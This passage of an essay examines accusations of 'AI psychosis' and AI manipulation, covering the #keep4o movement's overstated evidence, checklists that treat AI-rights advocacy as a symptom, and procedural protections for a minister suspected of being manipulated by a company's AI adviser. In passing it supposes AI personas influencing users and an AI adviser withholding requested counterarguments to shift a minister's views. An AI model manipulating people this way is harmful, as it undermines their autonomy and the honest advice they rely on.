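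The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) accuses the industry of using talk of "AI psychosis" to silence criticism, and complains that OpenAI staff mocked grieving users, including with an invitation to a "funeral" for the model. It also overstates its evidence. It cites Lai as proof that coercion predictably produces revolt, and quotes a rise in rights-based protest to 51.6%. That figure comes from only 31 posts, and Lai calls it suggestive and describes the results as associations. The movement also surveyed 604 people, and 47% of those using the model as an accessibility aid said their therapists viewed it positively, but the survey presumably attracted people who wanted to keep the model.

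Some descriptions of the problem treat a political opinion as a symptom. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* lists advocacy of AI rights among the things people often do after falling under the influence of certain chatbot personas. Even if that is accurate, others reach the same opinion through philosophy, and a checklist that included the opinion would flag them too. *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, an essay about these personas, says that psychosis is the exception and that many cases seem harmless.

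Demski's post also shows how someone like the minister could face this charge. He had heard a rumour that a high-ranking person, whom he did not name, had developed AI psychosis and kept their job, and he thought someone should leak it. He added that the rumour would be worrying even if false, because it was so plausible. A commenter predicted that in many workplaces and government departments, a leader would take an AI's advice and people who disliked the decision would say the leader had AI psychosis.

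### The harm of blocking an honest change

In a later essay in the series that introduced Daniel and his jazz concerts, Ammann argues that preventing legitimate value change can be a harm in itself. If so, a false alarm can do harm even when it only leaves someone with the values they already had. One of her reasons is freedom, since people who can't develop new values are not fully shaping their own lives, and whoever arbitrarily stops them exercises a kind of domination. Another reason, which comes from John Stuart Mill, is that people have often been wrong about what is right or valuable, so they should protect their ability to find out that they are wrong again.

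She also describes a way of blocking change without an accusation, drawing on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of value collapse. People notice what they value, so when an institution turns a value into a score, they attend to what the score measures and gradually stop noticing the rest. Students who pursue grades may lose sight of curiosity and then be unable to see what the grades leave out. AI systems could make this worse by pursuing the score more efficiently.

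One reader replied that people's deepest values are by definition the ones they don't want to change, and that only the values that serve the deepest ones should change. But the reader conceded that people are confused about which of their values are the deepest, and a tester would hardly be better at telling them apart.

A test for manipulation could itself cause value collapse. If the minister answered the same questions about liberty every month and any large change in her answers set off an alarm, she might start to think of liberty as whatever the questionnaire asked about. She would also learn that it is safe to keep her answers the same. In the earlier example, the test flagged 98 officials who had honestly changed their minds. That figure would not include officials who had begun to have doubts but kept quiet to avoid being flagged.

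### Protecting the person under suspicion

The accuser should have to prove what the company did. Parliament could still make the company explain itself, as judges do in undue influence cases, without requiring the minister to prove anything. Some manipulation would go undetected, especially if the company destroyed its records.

The criteria should also ignore the direction in which her views changed. They can count an adviser withholding counterarguments she asked for as a sign of manipulation, but not the fact that she now supports detention. Writing the criteria down before a case arises would make it harder to tailor them to an unpopular politician. Reviewers could still apply them more leniently to changes they like, so the reversed-direction check is still useful.

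Officials who kept their position should be tested in the same way as those who changed it. Suppose that 60 of 100 ministers who changed position had relied on an adviser with a stake in the outcome, and that 57 of 100 who kept their position had done the same. Relying on such an adviser would then be weak evidence that a minister's change of position came from manipulation. Testing both groups could also reveal a minister who kept their position because a company had talked them out of honest doubts. However, many more people would have to open their private conversations to inspection.

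An accused minister needs to be able to see the evidence and appeal to someone independent of her accusers. Grigorenko's case shows why a second opinion isn't enough, since the Soviet authorities sought one after the first panel had found him sane. A decision to clear someone should therefore stand unless new evidence appears. Investigators should also state at the start what would clear her, so that her accusers can't reinterpret each answer as another sign of manipulation. Appeals take time, and a manipulator could use that time to get the bill passed.

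Parliament may want to act before it is sure that the minister has been manipulated. If so, it should choose measures it can undo, such as replacing the adviser for a month, arranging independent advice or adding an expiry date to the bill. Removing the minister or publishing the suspicion would be much harder to reverse, because voters may remember the accusation after forgetting that the inquiry cleared her. Any restriction should end on a fixed date unless the accuser produces enough evidence to justify renewing it.
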